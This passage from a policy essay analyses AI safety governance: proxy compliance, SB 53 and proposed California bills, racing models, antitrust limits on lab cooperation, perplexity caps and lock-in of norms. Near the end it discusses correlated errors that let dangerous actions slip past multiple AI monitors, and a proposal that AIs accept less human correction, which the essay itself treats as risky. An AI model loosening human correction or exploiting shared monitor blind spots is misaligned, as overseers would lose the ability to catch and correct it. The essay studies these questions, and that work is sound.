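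*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) puts more trust in private standards. It argues that voluntary standards adapt faster than regulation, draw on more expertise and cross borders more easily. It accepts that they aren't binding and that industry can capture the process, but argues that regulation in practice is also slow and imperfect. Its examples of success include the internet, mobile networks and encryption.

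Most of those examples are more like plug standards than lamp tests. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies usually need regulatory, commercial or reputational pressure before they adopt a standard that protects other people. The IETF could apply little such pressure when browser makers ignored its rule on third-party cookies.

### Requirements that reward paperwork

A company can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, call this proxy compliance and explain it with a model of two firms, a vendor that sells an AI system and a business that uses it:

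1. The vendor decides how much to document its system and how much effort to put into reducing harm.
2. The business buys the system only if the documentation reaches a required minimum. It then decides how closely to monitor the system.
3. If harm occurs, a regulator can punish the vendor only with evidence. Documentation, monitoring and independent audits all make evidence more likely.

The vendor documents exactly as much as the minimum requires. Anything more would cost money and make it easier to catch. Its effort on safety follows this formula:

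effort = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure from ordinary evidence + exposure from independent audits)

Lock-in gives a supplier less reason to be careful, because a business that can't easily switch suppliers gains less from finding a fault and so monitors less.

Burnat and Davidson give an example in which the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to remove the risk completely:

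| Situation | Vendor's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard and there are no independent audits | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier and there are no independent audits | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier and independent audits are strong | 0.60 | 0% |

In the model, strong enough audits provably remove the problem, however hard it is to switch vendors. In the example, the audits must add about 0.42 to the vendor's exposure. Compulsory incident reports and liability for the harm itself also increase the vendor's effort.

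The result on audits depends heavily on the model's assumption that independent audits directly increase the vendor's exposure. The example also sets the penalty equal to the full social cost of the harm. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law counts as a catastrophe. With a penalty that small, the same strong audits would cut the chance of harm only from 60 per cent to about 59.9 per cent. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the penalty, but the calculation suggests that audits achieve little unless a bad one is expensive for the vendor.

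Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative. Their model has only one vendor, so it can't show whether a shakeout makes proxy compliance worse. They also warn that an audit can become a ceremony, since auditors and the companies they audit may share an interest in looking rigorous.

OpenAI's proposal for federal law, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, has a related weakness. It builds on commitments that frontier developers had already made voluntarily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including tests for severe risks, comparable reports and outside audits, depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For instance, reports can't be comparable until companies use the same tests. A legislature that required the reports first would probably get reports it couldn't compare.

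### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using regulation to serve their own interests.

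The charge is plausible in principle, because compliance has fixed costs. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost a developer at the $500 million threshold 1 per cent of its revenue, but would cost Anthropic less than 0.01 per cent. The leaders also spend the least to comply with a rule that copies what they already do. A law could both speed up a shakeout and lock in the survivors' practices.

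The thresholds partly address this, since California's framework duties don't apply to developers below the revenue threshold. Industry influence also seems to have mostly weakened these rules. California dropped its audits to satisfy opponents. A draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days to review a new model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. After industry objections, including some from Sacks, Trump signed a version that gave it 30 days.

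Developers of open-weight models have better grounds for complaint. The government finished its testing scheme in August but did not publish it, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that these companies don't know whether they can submit their models. Some fear that customers will move to closed models with a "government-approved" label. If that happened, the government would be acting as a gatekeeper, and smaller developers with no way to get approval could lose sales even though no rule forbade their products.

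### Rules that can be revised

Laws quickly become outdated in a field that changes every few months. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations counts the computing power a developer uses to train and modify a model. It doesn't mention the computing power used to train another company's model, even if the developer trained its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. A distilled model could therefore be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The legislature anticipated part of this problem when it noted that smaller companies' models might one day need their own law.

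From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide who SB 53 covers. The legislature must pass any change, which is slower than letting the attorney general make it, a power the legislature removed. SB 53 has no expiry date, so the old definitions stay in force if legislators do nothing. Browser makers and certificate issuers used a faster method for a simpler rule, voting once for a timetable that shortens certificate lifetimes in steps until 2029.

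A law can stay current without a new vote if it relies on standards set elsewhere. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national, international and industry-consensus standards, which can change without amending the statute. A state agency may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The reference to industry consensus has no such minimum, so if every leading developer relaxed a practice, the consensus would relax too.

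Outside auditors could notice that a rule has stopped working long before a legislature does, but only if they are free to look beyond the company's own checklist. In cloud computing, for example, audits follow the division of responsibility that the providers chose, which makes that division harder to change.

California may bring back the audits it dropped. On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced the ASSURE Act, which builds on SB 53. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also cover more companies and extend the rules to model development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports it, subject to technical corrections, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

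A second bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in AI research. The delay resembles one Amodei had proposed a few weeks earlier. White notes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that states are acting because Congress seems unable to agree. Mowshowitz endorses this bill too, but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year ago for fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation.

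Under this bill, the government could change the limits without passing another law. That would help it keep up with the technology, but a later administration could use the same power to raise the limits until they no longer constrained anyone.

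## Whether lock-in would make AI safer

A limit gives weak protection if a government can easily raise it, but a limit set at the wrong level does harm if nobody can change it. Locked-in norms would therefore make AI safer only if they were better than what companies would otherwise do. How careful they would otherwise be depends partly on how many of them are competing.

### Fewer teams in a race

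Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a random level of ability between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
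4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

If there is no disaster, the winning team gets 1 and a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, they all settle on the same level of safety:

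s = μ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

In a crowded race, each team takes more risks because it probably won't win. Suppose μ and e are both 1. With two teams, safety settles at 0.5. A team that cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49 wins one more race in every hundred, and each extra win is worth about 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But it already wins half of all races, and the chance of disaster in each of those wins rises by 1 percentage point, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team therefore gains by cutting further. With five teams, a team still gains 0.005 from the same cut but loses only 0.002, because it wins only a fifth of the races. All five keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2.

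The chance of disaster, with μ still at 1, is:

| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A shakeout from five teams to two reduces the risk in both columns, and reduces it much more if the survivors are less hostile to each other.

The model has no safety norms because each team chooses its own level of safety, but one is easy to add. If a locked-in norm held every team's safety at 0.9, the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent with any number of teams. At 0.3, the chance would be 70 per cent, which is lower than in the free race between five hostile teams but higher than in the race between two. So a mediocre norm could help in a crowded industry but do harm after a shakeout, if companies treated it as all they needed to do. A norm that sets only a minimum avoids this problem. Parekh describes Amodei's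 proposed federal law as a floor and not a ceiling.

Adding teams to a race doesn't always make it more dangerous. If each team knows its own ability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

The model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas AI companies that come second still have customers and can catch up within months. It assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although some of it makes AI models more useful. It leaves out laws, lawsuits and agreements. The model gives a good reason to think that the number of rivals matters, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

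### Cooperation and competition law

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging, and then agree to take fewer risks than the race would push them to take. Three of the leading AI companies have begun to cooperate on safety. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A few days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had quickly supported it.

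Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint safety tests and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust action might deter companies from cooperating even when the benefit was clear. An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than an exchange of test results, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, generally bars rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint pause in AI development could count as such an agreement. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic had raised.

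Lehane said he didn't expect to need an exemption, because airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information for safety reasons. That precedent covers sharing information, but not agreeing to fly fewer planes. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or issue waivers. In July, a Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation between AI companies.

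Many people suspected the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse. Law360 headlined its report *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

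Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what the law already allows. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that a court could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case in which professional engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected that defence. The same expert preferred guidance to a statute because technology might make the rules obsolete, and guidance is easier to withdraw.

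These objections are strongest against an agreement that the companies write and enforce themselves. It could lock in the leaders' safety practices and also protect their market position, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two effects apart. A shakeout would make this problem worse, because a smaller group of survivors could agree more easily, including on prices.

### Proposals for shared limits

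In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance could be verified. The last step matters most if a shakeout leaves survivors in both the United States and China. So far the two governments have moved towards setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

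Anthropic has also acted alone. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. This fits the record on pauses, since a company that acts alone chooses a delay it can tolerate.

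Amodei thinks a careful company can also raise its rivals' standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible while talented staff are scarce and can choose among several employers. It would weaken after a shakeout, when they would have fewer employers to choose from.

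The common limits that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability. They would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The penalty p in the condition for keeping a costly rule is therefore still unspecified.

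In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a serious argument against welcoming a shakeout for the sake of safety. Two companies may find it easier to agree on a limit than ten, but they could also hold a great deal of power over everybody else.

### Fixing a measure too early

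A shared limit requires companies to use the same measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

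Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that perplexity was useful for research and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could game the measure, and a cap on it would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

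In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress such a cap would miss. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier gained 20 points in a year, models at the cap would still gain about 10. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models, or to an industry where companies could make progress only through later training.

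A law that fixed a perplexity limit now would constrain one route to dangerous abilities but leave another open, and companies that stayed within the limit could cite their compliance as evidence of safety. This is the strongest argument against early lock-in, and it applies to any measure from a field this young. In this case, though, the largest developers are still debating the measure in public, and no one has yet based a rule on it.

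Publishing the scores could also make the race more dangerous. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the racing model, with two hostile teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both know each other's ability, because a leader with a close rival behind it cuts its safety to stay ahead. But companies need some such information to check that rivals are keeping to a limit. Publishing scores to enforce a limit could therefore slow the race, but publishing them without one could speed it up.

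### The same mistakes in different models

If every company uses the same safety methods, one flaw in those methods could affect every model. This happened with encryption, when many servers shared one default prime number.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They took the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

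| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered far more, with models agreeing about 13 points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues had found, using a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

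The best AI models already resemble one another, so a shakeout might reduce the diversity of models only slightly. Keeping ten developers in business wouldn't guarantee that their models fail in different ways.

Similar errors can have large effects. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none.

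Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one. Suppose that two companies' monitoring systems each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their misses were unrelated, 1 per cent of dangerous actions would get past both. If the second system missed half of the actions that the first one missed, 5 per cent would get past both.

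The study tested knowledge and judgement, not safety, and its models are much weaker than those of late 2026. Some of the agreement may be harmless, since many models will choose the same tempting wrong answer or be marked wrong by the same faulty answer key. The study did not test whether one attack could get past several companies' safeguards, which would be better evidence on whether a common norm is dangerous.

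### Would today's norms matter for later models?

Both sides of the argument so far assume that today's norms will still affect safety when models are much more capable, but there are two reasons to doubt this.

Lock-in might not make AI safer, because safety methods go out of date. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a norm that the industry had fixed in 2023 would have been mostly irrelevant within three years, and the norms of 2026 might become irrelevant too.

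The other, more pessimistic doubt is that if no existing method can control an AI much more capable than people, it makes no difference whether one company uses these methods or ten do. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the risk depends on how developers train models, inspect them and hold them back, though as the head of an AI company he has a reason to think so. A better reply is that some norms don't depend on the methods working. Independent tests, incident reports and a readiness to stop determine whether anyone catches a failure in time, but companies have found the readiness to stop the hardest of these norms to keep.

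The reply to the first doubt is that one generation of AI helps to build the next, so an obsolete method can still shape what replaces it. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. As Forethought argues, supervisors under pressure would probably carry the old rules over to each new model. If companies use older models to grade newer ones, the study of shared errors suggests that the graders will approve of faults they have themselves. Forethought adds that models learn from what people write about AI on the internet, so a new model could pick up habits from descriptions of Claude or ChatGPT. Later training might remove much of that effect.

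A compulsory wait between model generations would give companies time to reconsider their rules. In Forethought's scenario, where intelligence doubles weekly, nine weeks would produce about nine generations of models. A 14-day wait for each generation would extend that to about six months, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would extend it to between 20 and 29 months. Speed limits are usually meant to let safety research catch up, but they could also keep old rules from becoming permanent by accident.

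### How long could the effects last?

In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, William MacAskill argues that some choices made this century could affect civilisation for as long as it lasts. He thinks this is possible even though hardly any past arrangement has survived for long, because the things that usually end arrangements may themselves come to an end.

Rulers have always died, and they couldn't fix the values of the people who came after them. Advanced AI could change that. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, store copies in several places, and regularly bring back the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. People might live indefinitely, design AI successors that share their values, or alter their own minds so that no argument could change their beliefs. Outside disruption could also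 fade. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face few new technologies, and a single world power would face no rivals. Even without a world power, borders might stay fixed if defence became much easier than attack.

MacAskill adds that a temporary hold on power may be enough to start with. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty in how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He isn't confident that any of these events will happen.

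The evidence for these mechanisms is thin because they depend on technologies that don't exist yet, and the evidence that company norms could last as long is much weaker. Each of MacAskill's mechanisms removes a normal source of change, such as death, competition or invention, but all three can still change an AI company's safety framework. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. The old encryption versions and the export ciphers lasted about 15 years longer than they should have, a long time in computing but not in history. MacAskill is concerned with values and doesn't argue that company policies will last.

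A company's rules could still have very long-lasting effects if the company survived the shakeout, its AI became powerful enough to run important institutions, somebody gave it that role, and nobody could then revise its values. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. These odds are invented, and the real ones could be far lower. Because the stakes are so high, even a small chance would justify some care over what goes into a model specification, but it would not justify predicting that today's rules will endure.

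### Keeping norms changeable

The first of Forethought's two practical proposals is to prepare alternatives before anyone needs them. A company could write a second version of its model specification and consult the people who would have to approve it. It could also build training data and tests for the new behaviour, try it internally on small models, and then release a model with that behaviour to a limited number of users. Switching would then take much less time and argument.

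Forethought's main example is how far a model should accept human correction. It thinks the best future may need AIs that act more independently. Others would see a quick way to loosen human control as a danger in itself. That objection applies to the whole proposal, because a company that can replace a bad norm in a week can drop a good one just as quickly if its owner or a government insists. A company could reduce the danger by fully preparing changes but requiring outside approval before using them, at least when they would loosen a safeguard.

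The second proposal is to watch for what Forethought calls "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no settled defaults and the first ones may stick. For instance, models have no consistent way of treating people they deal with on somebody else's behalf. A version of Claude that ran a vending machine might give far too good a deal to a customer who asked nicely, or might drive an extremely hard bargain. Nobody has settled how honest an AI should be with the other side in a negotiation, or whether it should give in to threats. Nor has anyone settled how an AI should behave when it can see a user's room through a camera and infer private facts from it.

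Forethought admits that companies may not be able to tell which default is best. It can name only a few qualities that would be good in almost any future, such as deep honesty and a refusal to serve the interests of a small group. But choosing carefully at the start takes little effort compared with changing a default that businesses depend on, as the history of third-party cookies suggests.
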